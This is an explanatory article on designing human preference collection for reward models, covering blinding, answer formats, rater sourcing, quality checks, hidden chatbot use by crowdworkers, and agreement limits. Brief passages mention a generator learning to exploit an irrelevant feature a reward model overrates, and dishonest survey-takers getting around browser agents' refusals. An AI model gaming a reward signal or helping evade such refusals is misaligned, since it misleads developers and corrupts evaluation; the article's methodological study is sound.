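A 6% penalty is compatible with the much larger swings Zhu and colleagues found. When two texts are almost equally good, a slight dislike of one label is enough to decide the choice, and a forced choice records slight and strong preferences the same way. Seeing "Human" and "AI" side by side may also have made workers think more about the labels.

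Neither experiment lets us compare the effects of the text and the label on one rating scale. Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University made that comparison by giving human and AI stories both true and false labels. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and the belief that a person had written them added another 3%, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). AI stories with a human label got the highest ratings, according to the publisher in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Here the text mattered more than the label, but with only three stories of each kind, the result may reflect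 these six stories more than human and AI writing in general.

About 900 other people guessed where such stories came from, and were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. If random guessing would have scored 50%, the 39% result suggests that readers noticed a difference but misread it, as they did with the poems, although news reports took the results to mean that people can't tell the difference.

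Labels showing who wrote a text can also remove an advantage it has when unlabeled. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, participants told a personal story and then rated their empathy with other stories. Without labels, stories that ChatGPT wrote in response to the participant's own scored 4.30, compared with 3.96 for human stories. With labels, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer significant. But when the AI stories came from a ready-made collection, participants felt more empathy for the human stories even without labels.

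The effect of labels on what people do is less clear. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story but made no difference to how long they read or how much money or work they offered. Some of the penalty may therefore be disapproval that people express in a rating but don't act on.

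### Why blinding is part of the measurement

A preference test is supposed to measure the output, but if raters can see who made it, the win rate also reflects their view of the maker, and the two effects can't be separated from the win rate alone. With Zhu and colleagues' texts, a tester could have made either the people or the machines win by a wide margin just by choosing the labels. Hiding the source (blinding) therefore affects what the test measures as well as how fair it is.

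The same applies when the choices become training data. A reward model normally has no access to the labels, so if raters chose texts because of their labels, it will learn to reward whatever features those texts share, such as their length or tone. In ordinary preference collection, both outputs usually come from models, so the label to hide is the name of the model or company. Blinding is still needed when language models are the judges. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) finds that labels bias them too, and Read reports, after hearing one of its authors, Wouter Haverals, that their bias is even stronger than people's.

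Raters in a blind test can still guess which outputs came from AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many believed that even the real photograph was synthetic. People who thought the image was AI were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and their view of its quality was lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. Some of them may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet. Still, such guesses could also influence blind preference tests, and a text's win rate could fall over time, without any change to the text, if people turn against its style. Read expects this to happen to any style that people learn to associate with AI, as it already has to the em dash on social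 media.

Testers can check whether beliefs about the source affect raters' preferences by asking raters, after they have stated all their preferences, which outputs they thought were generated. If testers ask earlier, raters may judge the source instead of the quality. Showing some raters randomly chosen source labels is a stronger check, because it shows how much a belief about the source changes the result.

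Some readers care who wrote a story, and that isn't always an error. A person who wants to read about someone's real experience has a reason to reject an invented one, however well written. A blind test can't detect this preference. A publisher deciding whether to sell AI fiction labeled as such would learn more from a test with true labels, while a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a blind one.

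### Which question suits which purpose

Asking people "which is real?" suits systems meant to imitate. A program that restores colour to old photographs should produce pictures that look like photographs, and a synthetic voice for someone who has lost their own should sound like a person. The question also suits research on deception, which tests whether people can detect a forged image or a machine posing as a human. Developers who want realism can use the answers as a reward in training.

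For summaries, explanations and advice, "which is better?" is usually the right question, because a reader who wants a clear summary has little reason to care whether it sounds like a person. Training for human-likeness could even make a system worse at these tasks. Few people would want tax help from an assistant that talks like GPT-4.5's slangy persona. The preference question also suits matters of taste, such as which of two poems someone enjoys more, as long as nobody assumes the preferred poem is the more human one.

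Some products need both tests. An audiobook voice, for instance, should sound human and be pleasant to listen to for ten hours. Testers could ask one group of listeners whether the voice sounds human and another whether it is pleasant, so that suspicion that the voice is synthetic doesn't affect the answers about pleasantness.

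## Designing the comparison task

Before a rater compares the two goldfish poems, a tester chooses the prompt, the models that respond to it, the wording of the question put to the rater and the answers the rater may give. Each choice can change the label used to train the reward model.

### The prompt and the two outputs

Many developers take their prompts from real users. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia, with prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of conversations between people and chatbots. The age of a collection can matter. The ShareGPT conversations date from before April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that people asked easier questions then because the models were weaker. Two answers to an easy question are often about equally good, so raters have less to choose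 between.

Language models can also write the prompts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted questions hard enough to need a long research report. They collected linked facts from web pages, had a model write questions that connect several of the facts, and used GPT-5 to rephrase the questions more naturally. This lets testers control the difficulty, but real users may rarely ask such questions.

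The two answers in a comparison can come from one model or two. For each HelpSteer3 prompt, Nvidia used two different models from a set of 17. A developer who wants to improve one model can instead take both answers from it, so that the labels concern the kind of text it writes. With two models, the reward model may also learn to recognise the style of the usual winner.

Testers then hide where the outputs came from. Lv and colleagues removed model names and settings from the reports. When Zhang and colleagues compared real and generated forum answers, they also hid vote counts, dates and authors' names, because raters could have seen from the vote count how popular an answer had been.

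Most testers also randomise which output comes first, in case raters favour a position. *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, randomises the left-right order for each pair. HelpSteer3's labels run from −3, favouring the first answer, to +3, favouring the second. The average label was −0.003, so neither position had an advantage overall, but for programming questions it was −0.128, a slight lean towards the first answer. Raters may have favoured the first position, or the stronger models may have come first slightly more often.

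### The wording of the question

The question "Which is better?" leaves raters to decide what counts as better. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If these two raters disagree about an answer, it may be because they answered different questions, not because their tastes differ. Testers would have to ask them how they understood the word, since both would probably give the same answers if the question were repeated.

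Wording can also sway raters who all understand the question the same way. In a classic experiment, people chose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference only when asked for one, from whatever the question brings to mind. Much of their evidence comes from surveys and psychology experiments rather than comparisons of model outputs. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. Wording is therefore more likely to matter for close pairs and for questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

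Guidelines can make the question more precise. Lv and colleagues asked for one overall choice but named four criteria: whether the report answers the question, and how useful, complete and coherent it is. When these conflicted, raters had to prioritize them in that order. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters were to check code for comments and an established coding style. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), raters of screen designs had to ignore placeholder text and images that hadn't loaded.

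Such rules probably make raters more consistent, but they also transfer part of the judgement from the raters to the testers.

### Forced choices, ties and finer answers

A forced choice, with no option to declare a tie, is the simplest answer format. Lv and colleagues chose it after a pilot study in which ties clustered around borderline pairs and made those the noisiest part of the data. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. This doesn't remove the uncertainty. If two reports are equally good and three experts each choose at random, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and the dataset will show a unanimous winner.

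Allowing ties causes a different problem, because raters disagree about when to use them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists compare Chinese paintings. At least one never called a tie, while another called one in about 26% of judgements. Specialists who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, write that it is hard to set a standard for how similar two videos must be to count as equal.

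A tie also doesn't show whether both outputs were good or both were useless. Some testers therefore add an option for two bad outputs. In HelpSteer3, this option is "neither response is valid", and Nvidia removes a comparison if even one rater picks it.

Graded answers record how strongly a rater prefers the winner. HelpSteer3 raters choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for either side. *WorldJen* has three similar grades and no tie, so raters who see no difference also use "slightly better" for their best guess. It stores the grades but ranks the video models only by which video won each comparison.

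Grades can depend on who manages the raters. In HelpSteer3, raters from Scale AI graded general, scientific and programming questions, and most often gave a firm "better". Raters from the company Translated graded non-English prompts and gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, though the non-English prompts may also have been easier. A reward model trained on these grades could learn to score responses differently because of how each company's raters grade, even when the responses are equally good.

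Ranking five summaries produces ten pairwise comparisons from one reading of the source text, but it is harder work for the rater. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested two interfaces on six trained raters at Google. When raters picked the best of five summaries, their average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, agreement on the top choice was 0.46.

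The ranking task came with a new interface, though, and the raters had used the old one for six months. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. The new interface also let raters highlight words. All six said this was useful, but one never used it, which is a reason for testers to check raters' behavior as well as their feedback.

Asking raters to judge each criterion separately can show why an output won. In the MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, four raters per pair gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A single overall label would not show that the winning output was, for instance, more helpful but less truthful.

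Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, combined both approaches for search on the Chinese platform RedNote. Experts scored each answer on separate criteria and also ranked the answers overall. One group saw only the query and the answers, while another also saw an automated judge's reasoning, which could help them notice subtle errors but also make them trust the judge too much. Senior experts resolved disagreements between the groups.

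The criteria can be broken down further into yes/no questions. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier video project whose raters agreed about 89% of the time on such checklists. Checklists suit faults that a rater can point to, such as a hand with six fingers, but would be less useful for deciding which of two goldfish poems is funnier.

### Time spent and reasons given

Raters can answer before they have properly looked at both outputs, so some testers enforce a procedure. Lv and colleagues told their experts to note what the question asked for, read both reports in full without comparing them, and then go through the two side by side. They expected this to take 10 to 15 minutes and had any pair judged again if an expert finished in under three minutes.

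*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies time limits after the votes are collected. Its 6,858 website comparisons come from Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models. The dataset includes only votes from users who spent between 60 seconds and ten minutes with the websites. This removes careless votes but also some good ones, because a user can often see within seconds that a page is badly laid out. The remaining comparisons may therefore be harder than those Arena users usually face.

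Many testers also ask raters for a short written reason for their choice. Lv and colleagues used these reasons only for quality control. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, raters wrote their reasons in a follow-up session and could revise their earlier choice if their thinking had changed.

The reasons raters give may not reveal what influenced them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, used a language model to sort raters' explanations by what they mentioned. About 90% mentioned something close to the criteria in the guidelines, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned how far the answer echoed the prompt. The paper presents this as a sign that advising raters to concentrate on substance had worked. But raters who have just read that advice are unlikely to write that they chose an answer for its layout, even if they did.

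### From several answers to one label

When several people judge a pair, researchers have to combine their judgements into one label. Suppose two raters find the second answer slightly better and one finds the first slightly better. On HelpSteer3's scale these judgements are +1, +1 and −1. Nvidia averages the three most similar judgements and rounds the result, so here 0.33 becomes 0, a tie. It publishes ties but doesn't use them to train reward models. With the forced choice used by Lv and colleagues, the second answer would win two votes to one and get the same label as if the vote had been unanimous.

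HelpSteer3 also leaves out pairs on which even the three most similar judgements are far apart. This removes careless work, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ.

### How the label formats developed

Four earlier projects used quite different formats. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) collected comparisons of summaries, and InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) collected rankings. The other two projects were Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) and Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023).

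| Dataset | What raters did | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Compared two summaries of one text | A position on a nine-point scale between the two |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Judged four to nine answers singly, then ranked them | A ranking with ties, plus a score from 1 to 7 and yes/no labels for each answer |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn | The reply they chose and the one they rejected |
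| Llama 2, 2023 | Wrote a prompt and compared two answers | The winner, one of four strengths, and whether each answer was safe |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Compared two answers to an existing prompt | One of six graded choices or "neither response is valid", with a short reason |

In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from the reply the rater chose, so each choice also shaped the next prompt. For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training. Meta kept safety separate from helpfulness because the two can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request may be very helpful but unsafe.

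The formats are therefore not interchangeable, even though a developer can reduce all of them to pairs of a better and a worse output. Gooding and colleagues complain that the summarisation and Anthropic papers contain little about their interface design or its effects.

### Whether comparing is better than rating

The usual argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the average score each of their painting specialists gave ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. If one person's 3 is another's 4, the average score reflects the raters' habits as well as the quality of the paintings. Two people who use the scale differently can still agree on which of two paintings is better.

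The team tested rating and pairwise comparison on the same 150 paintings, 50 of each of three kinds. A different group of five specialists judged each kind. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day rest, they compared 612 pairs of each kind, half of all the possible pairs, on the same five qualities. Rating took the 15 specialists about 7 hours in total, and comparing took about 108.

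Comparisons took more hours than ratings but produced more agreement. Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings match, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When the team converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs, all five specialists agreed on 28.7% of them, compared with 42.4% for direct comparison. The gain was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, the two vaguest of the five qualities.

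The ranking from a single specialist's comparisons, which took about 7 hours on average, had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five specialists' comparisons. The ratings of three specialists, which took about an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.910 with those of all five. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since each method has its own final ranking and three specialists naturally resemble a panel of five more than one does. Still, they suggest that adding raters may be a faster way to get a stable ranking than asking for comparisons. Comparisons may also need less than 108 hours, because when Zhao and colleagues used a model's judgements to estimate how many pairs were necessary, the ranking settled well before 612 pairs.

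Two features of the study may have helped the comparisons. The specialists already knew the paintings from the rating phase, as the team acknowledges. Each specialist also chose the first painting in a pair more often than the second, at rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. The better painting may have come first more often. But if the specialists shared a habit of choosing the first painting and saw the pairs in the same order, some of their agreement came from that habit rather than from the paintings.

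The 108 hours of comparisons put the paintings in order but didn't show how good any of them was. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the specialists' ratings, which took less time to collect. They chose a few paintings on whose ratings the specialists closely agreed and made them fixed points on the five-point scale. With these fixed points, two methods of calculating scores from the comparisons differed by an average of 0.16 points, down from 0.28.

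Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs, picking the better one or calling them equal. The two methods produced different results in about 60% of 500 comparisons. Most of these conflicts were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, about a third of the cases in which both produced a winner.

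People also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others, gave half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The scores and choices agree about 63% of the time under the same rule. The two figures come from separate checks, but they suggest that changing the method made about as much difference as changing the rater.

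A single judge can also give conflicting answers, so differences between raters can't be the whole explanation. In *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a language model both scored and compared items from robot videos, and its scores conflicted with its choices for 20.15% of pairs. The team changed the scores to fit the choices because comparisons had matched human experts' rankings better.

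Whether people score answers or choose between them can affect which model seems best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2% and unselected answers 33.9%. When people gave scores instead, the two reward models improved the win rate over unselected answers by 4.3 and 5.0 points.

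The researchers conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained in the same way, but the evidence supports only one side of this. Over 553 prompts, the difference between 4.3 and 5.0 points is about four answers. The results do show that training on choices has an advantage, but only when people judge by choosing, so a developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may overestimate the improvement.

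For some tasks, judging one item at a time works better than comparing two. Lian and colleagues asked five raters to judge generated videos for faults such as deformed bodies and impossible movements. Raw agreement was 77% when raters gave single videos a pass or a fail, but only 55% when they compared two. Raters are more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer possible answers, but agreement was still higher for pass or fail on a measure that corrects for this (0.49 compared with 0.35).

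This result is compatible with the one for paintings. A rater can notice a deformed hand without seeing another video, and may have no good way to choose between two videos that both have one. Artistic merit is a matter of degree, and a second painting gives the rater something to judge the first against. Comparisons therefore suit questions of degree where no clear standard exists. For visible faults, and for any decision that depends on whether an output is good enough, single judgements are a better fit.

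### Choosing the pairs

Extra votes help much less when two outputs are nearly equal. Suppose 80% of possible raters would prefer the first of two poems. A single rater will pick the other poem 20% of the time, but a majority of three will do so only about 10% of the time. If only 60% would prefer the first poem, those figures rise to 40% and about 35%. Gooding and colleagues report that in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, compared with about 80% of the easiest.

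Pairs of very unequal quality get reliable labels, but a reward model that can already tell the better output from the worse learns almost nothing from them. Lv and colleagues avoided these pairs by discarding reports with obvious faults and comparing the best two that remained. Those two may be nearly equal in quality, which is one reason the comparison required several experts and a long reading procedure.

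Pairs also go out of date. As the policy trains, it produces outputs unlike any that raters have seen, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons while the policy learned. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used its latest models to write the answers, because the reward model would otherwise lose accuracy on the new kinds of output. The HelpSteer3 answers come from models that were popular in August 2024. They can still help train a reward model to penalize those models' mistakes, but a newer policy is likely to make different ones.

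A pair normally consists of two outputs for the same prompt. Lian and colleagues argue that the prompts don't have to match when each output has its own pass or fail label. They treat every video that passed as better than every video that failed. If 50 out of 100 videos pass, this gives 2,500 pairs from 100 judgements, and raters never have to choose between two similar videos.

They also pair the passing videos with one another and label these pairs as ties. Without the ties, a reward model could score a few passing videos much higher because of some irrelevant feature, and a generator could then learn to produce that feature. They don't pair the failures this way, since one failed video can be far worse than another.

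This approach works less well when some prompts are easier than others. Videos of a calm lake will pass more often than videos of gymnasts, so a reward model could learn to give lakes high scores instead of recognising faults. The approach also needs a standard that applies to every prompt. "Are the bodies deformed?" is such a standard, but it makes little sense to ask whether a poem about a goldfish is better than an explanation of tax law.

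### A worked example: Voice Showdown

Scale AI applies many of these design choices in a public ranking of voice models, described in *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The comparisons take place on ChatLab, Scale's chat platform, where people talk to a model of their choice. They interrupt ordinary use on fewer than 5% of spoken prompts. The system doesn't offer one after prompts shorter than five seconds or filler such as "okay" or "thanks".

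When a comparison appears, the user's current model and a second model answer the same prompt. The answers are text in one version of the test and speech in the other. The system chooses the second model partly by how uncertain the result of the pairing still is. It also waits until both models are ready before showing either answer, so that users don't prefer one just because it was faster.

Hiding the models is harder with speech, because users would recognise the current model by its voice. The system gives that model a new voice for the comparison. It also matches the two voices by gender, since users might prefer a male or a female voice regardless of the response. This seems to have worked, as users showed almost no preference for the model they had been using.

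One spoken answer always plays before the other, which gives it a small advantage. The reported effect would give it about 51 wins in 100 against an otherwise equal answer, and the ranking corrects for this.

Users must listen to at least three seconds of each answer before they vote. This prevents votes from people who haven't listened at all, but a thirty-second answer can still lose because of its first few words. Users can vote for one of the answers, or choose "both good" or "both bad". The ranking counts both kinds of tie as half a win for each model, so it can't show whether users were happy with either answer.

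After voting on speech, users say whether the losing model misheard, gave insufficient content or had a worse-sounding voice. They can select more than one reason and add a comment. The reasons don't affect the ranking, but they show how models fail. For OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5, 51% of the complaints were about mishearing, while those about Qwen 3 Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were almost all about how it sounded. Mishearing was the main complaint early in conversations, but users complained more about content from the eleventh turn onwards.

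The ranking mainly reflects casual talk. About 40% of the prompts were chitchat and 33% were open questions, while each kind of technical task made up less than 3%. A company that wants a voice assistant for engineers would need to run comparisons on its own prompts, because the model people most enjoy chatting with may not be the best at explaining a wiring diagram.

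## Who the raters are and how far they agree

An engineer and a casual user may prefer different explanations of the same wiring diagram, because the engineer may spot a wrong connection while the casual user may pick the explanation that is easier to follow. Testers therefore have to decide whose judgement they want. When raters disagree, testers also have to work out whether someone was careless or the raters want different things.

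### Where raters come from

Crowdworkers are the easiest raters to find in large numbers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people on two online platforms $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that crowdworkers mainly work for the money. Researchers who label data for their own model also want the model to work. Crowdworkers may get tired, misunderstand the task or click the same answer every time, and researchers can't watch them because they work remotely. They also usually work with prompts that somebody else wrote.

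Screened contractors cost more to recruit because the tester has to assess them first. In an early example, OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT in 2022 by having them flag sensitive passages and rank outputs, aiming for about 75% agreement with its researchers' own answers. This half of the screening favoured people who already judged as the researchers did. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, for which OpenAI aimed for a grade of six out of seven from its researchers, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

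The contractors did not represent the general public. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted.

Domain experts can catch mistakes that other raters miss, but they are scarce and their time is expensive. The 15 painting specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study needed about 108 hours for their comparisons. Some projects use graduate students instead. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several media, a small group of PhD students applied written criteria, which leave less room for personal or cultural differences. Such a group is suited to judging which output meets a criterion, but it can't show what the wider public likes.

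Volunteers vote for free and write their own prompts. An Arena user who asks for a packing list knows what the trip is for and can tell which list would help. But the tester knows little about these users and can't control what they ask.

Scale AI has tried to combine paid and voluntary work. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), the company gives its contributors free access to leading models. As in Voice Showdown, comparisons occasionally interrupt everyday use, and people can skip them or opt out. Scale also knows each contributor's country, age, education and profession. Gu contrasts this with leaderboards that depend on hobbyists, although people who sign up to produce data for AI companies aren't typical users either.

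The number of raters varied widely across projects in 2025 and 2026. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used three unpaid raters from their own organisation in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, while Ying, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a pool of 400 crowdworkers in *WBENCH*.

### Quality control from briefing to final check

WBench tests models that generate video worlds in which a user can move around and act. Ying and colleagues scored most of the tests automatically and collected human comparisons to check those scores. Raters watched two videos side by side and judged one aspect at a time, such as whether the scene obeyed the laws of physics. They could choose either video, call a tie or discard the pair. Three raters judged each of the 13,515 comparisons.

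Raters first had a 30-minute briefing on the aspects they would judge and on common mistakes, such as marking down a video for poor picture quality when the question was about movement. Each rater then judged 20 practice pairs with known answers and had to get at least 80% right. Someone guessing between two answers would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so this test removes almost everyone who isn't trying. The researchers also used the practice errors to clarify instructions that raters had misunderstood.

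During the main work, 5% of the tasks were gold items, pairs with an obvious winner that the researchers had verified. If a rater's accuracy on these fell below 85%, the team reviewed their work. If the 400 people shared the work equally, each made about 100 judgements, including about five gold items, so a single mistake would lower a rater's score to 80%. A rater who gets 90% of gold items right on average would therefore fall below the threshold about 41% of the time. This does little harm if it only leads to a review, but it would be unfair to withhold pay because of it.

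Gold items have to be easy so that researchers can be sure of the answer. These items catch raters who aren't paying attention, but a rater can pass every one and still guess on the close pairs. Repeated items can help detect this guessing. The tester shows the same pair again later, ideally with the sides swapped, and checks whether the rater gives the same answer. Ying and colleagues don't list repeats among their checks, though they did remove some work based on completion time.

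The majority of the three raters decided each label. Finally, experts checked samples of the finished work, sent back any batch with a sampled accuracy below 80%, and corrected ambiguous labels. The experts could therefore overrule the crowd, which is reasonable when the question is whether an object passed through a wall, but would replace the public's taste with the experts' if the question were which video looks nicer.

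### Raters who ask a language model

A crowdworker who passes the task to a chatbot may get past most of these checks, because they assume that a careless rater answers badly. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

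A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave a similar task to 168 workers on Prolific. About 53% of them copied or pasted text, compared with 89% in the earlier study. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries by workers who copied or pasted as synthetic, but only 9% of the others. By these figures, about a third of all the summaries were machine-written.

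The gap between the platforms was much wider in a survey Xu and Malkin ran in July and August 2025. They asked 250 Americans multiple-choice and open questions about privacy and drones. On the basic version of the survey, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model for at least one open answer. Every participant had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so a high rating did not rule out suspected use.

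Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a language model, or distinguish participants who used one to fix their grammar from those who used one to generate the whole answer. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the basic version had only four suspected cases, so the drop could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced the use of language models but also lowered the quality of the answers.

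They found no participants using browser agents, AI systems that can operate a web page by themselves. When they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on the survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer questions meant for people. A dishonest participant might find a way around these refusals, and the products may have changed since.

All three studies involved writing, so their rates of chatbot use may not apply to raters who only choose between two outputs. Choosing is quicker, so workers have less to gain from a chatbot. But chatbot use is also harder to detect, since a click leaves no text to classify and few keystrokes to examine. Requiring a written reason for each choice would give testers text to check, but it would also make a chatbot more useful to workers.

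### Published agreement figures

In the best-known datasets, two raters who see the same pair often disagree. The kappa values in this table come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors who took no screening test | 77.3% |
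| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Three to five raters per pair | Kappa 0.389 |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Four raters per pair | Kappa 0.268 |

The percentages include agreement by chance. Kappa corrects for it, and the version used here counts strong disagreements more heavily than slight ones, so the two measures can't be compared directly. The unscreened InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones, so there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent.

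More recent projects report higher figures. In *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above a usual range of 60% to 75%. The PhD students who worked on Omni-Reward reached 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, but the project discarded 15% of its samples because the students couldn't agree on a winner. Such a dataset lacks the arguable cases that a model will encounter in use.

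Helping raters can also make their labels more consistent. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), new raters relabelled a set of pairs, and their labels matched the original human ones 81% of the time on one measure and 76% on another. Help from a language model and similar examples to consult raised these figures to 93% and 84%. The rise may be partly because the assistance steers everyone towards the same answer. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of samples. If several crowdworkers secretly asked chatbots, their agreement would probably rise, and the tester might mistake this for good work.

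Raters can agree with one another and still disagree with the researchers who hired them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, in which raters chose the best of four outputs, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The researchers and their hired raters agreed on 38% of choices in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. The researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of a small subset.

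### How disagreement limits a reward model's score

Developers often test a reward model by checking how many of the raters' choices it predicts. Even a model that always predicted the more popular output would be wrong whenever the rater in the test data chose the other one. The best possible score therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs of outputs.

Take the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened contractors, and ignore ties. Suppose that every pair divides people in the same proportion, with a share p preferring the more popular output. Two raters agree when both choose it or both reject it, so

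p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

which gives p ≈ 0.84. The ideal reward model would match a single rater's choice 84% of the time. Now suppose instead that everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and the rest divide people evenly. Two raters still agree about 73% of the time, but the ideal reward model now also scores only about 73%, because nothing can predict a coin toss. Any other spread of disagreement puts the limit somewhere between these two figures.

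A score of 73% could therefore come from an excellent reward model or a mediocre one. Testing against the majority of several raters raises the limit, since fewer of the labels reflect a minority view. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is safer still, because the same disagreement affects both scores. *DualEval* (2026) does this with human votes from a model arena, leaving out ties. A proprietary reward model predicted 74% of the votes on coding and 87.5% of those on mathematics, while a public one predicted 57% and 71%. Disagreement among the voters can't explain why the public model did worse. It may be part of the reason both models did better on mathematics, where people can usually check which answer is right.

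### Three people and 150 pairs

Weng and colleagues trained a small language model with a new kind of reward and tested whether people liked the result. Three non-expert raters compared its answers with those of the original model on the same 150 prompts, without knowing which model had written which.

| Rater | Trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 |
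| Rater 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 |
| Rater 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 |
| Majority | 76 | 61 | 13 |

Rater 2 preferred the trained model on 55% of the pairs and Rater 3 on 45%, so they must have disagreed on at least 19 pairs. They may have disagreed on many more, because two raters can have the same total while choosing differently on individual pairs.

Most of the visible difference between the three raters comes from how often they called a tie. When they did pick a winner, they chose the trained model 84%, 83% and 85% of the time. They therefore largely agreed about the models but differed on how large a difference had to be before they picked a winner. Weng et al. treat the exercise as a rough check rather than a proper human evaluation, which is fair given that it involved three colleagues and 150 prompts.

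### What extra votes can fix

A common response to disagreement is to ask more people and take the majority's answer. Suppose each rater matches the majority view of all possible raters 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A panel of three gets the majority view if all three match it or exactly two do:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

The same calculation for five raters gives 84%. The panels do better than their members because when one person makes a mistake, the others usually outvote them. If the raters tend to make the same mistake, for example because an answer is wrong but convincing, extra votes help much less.

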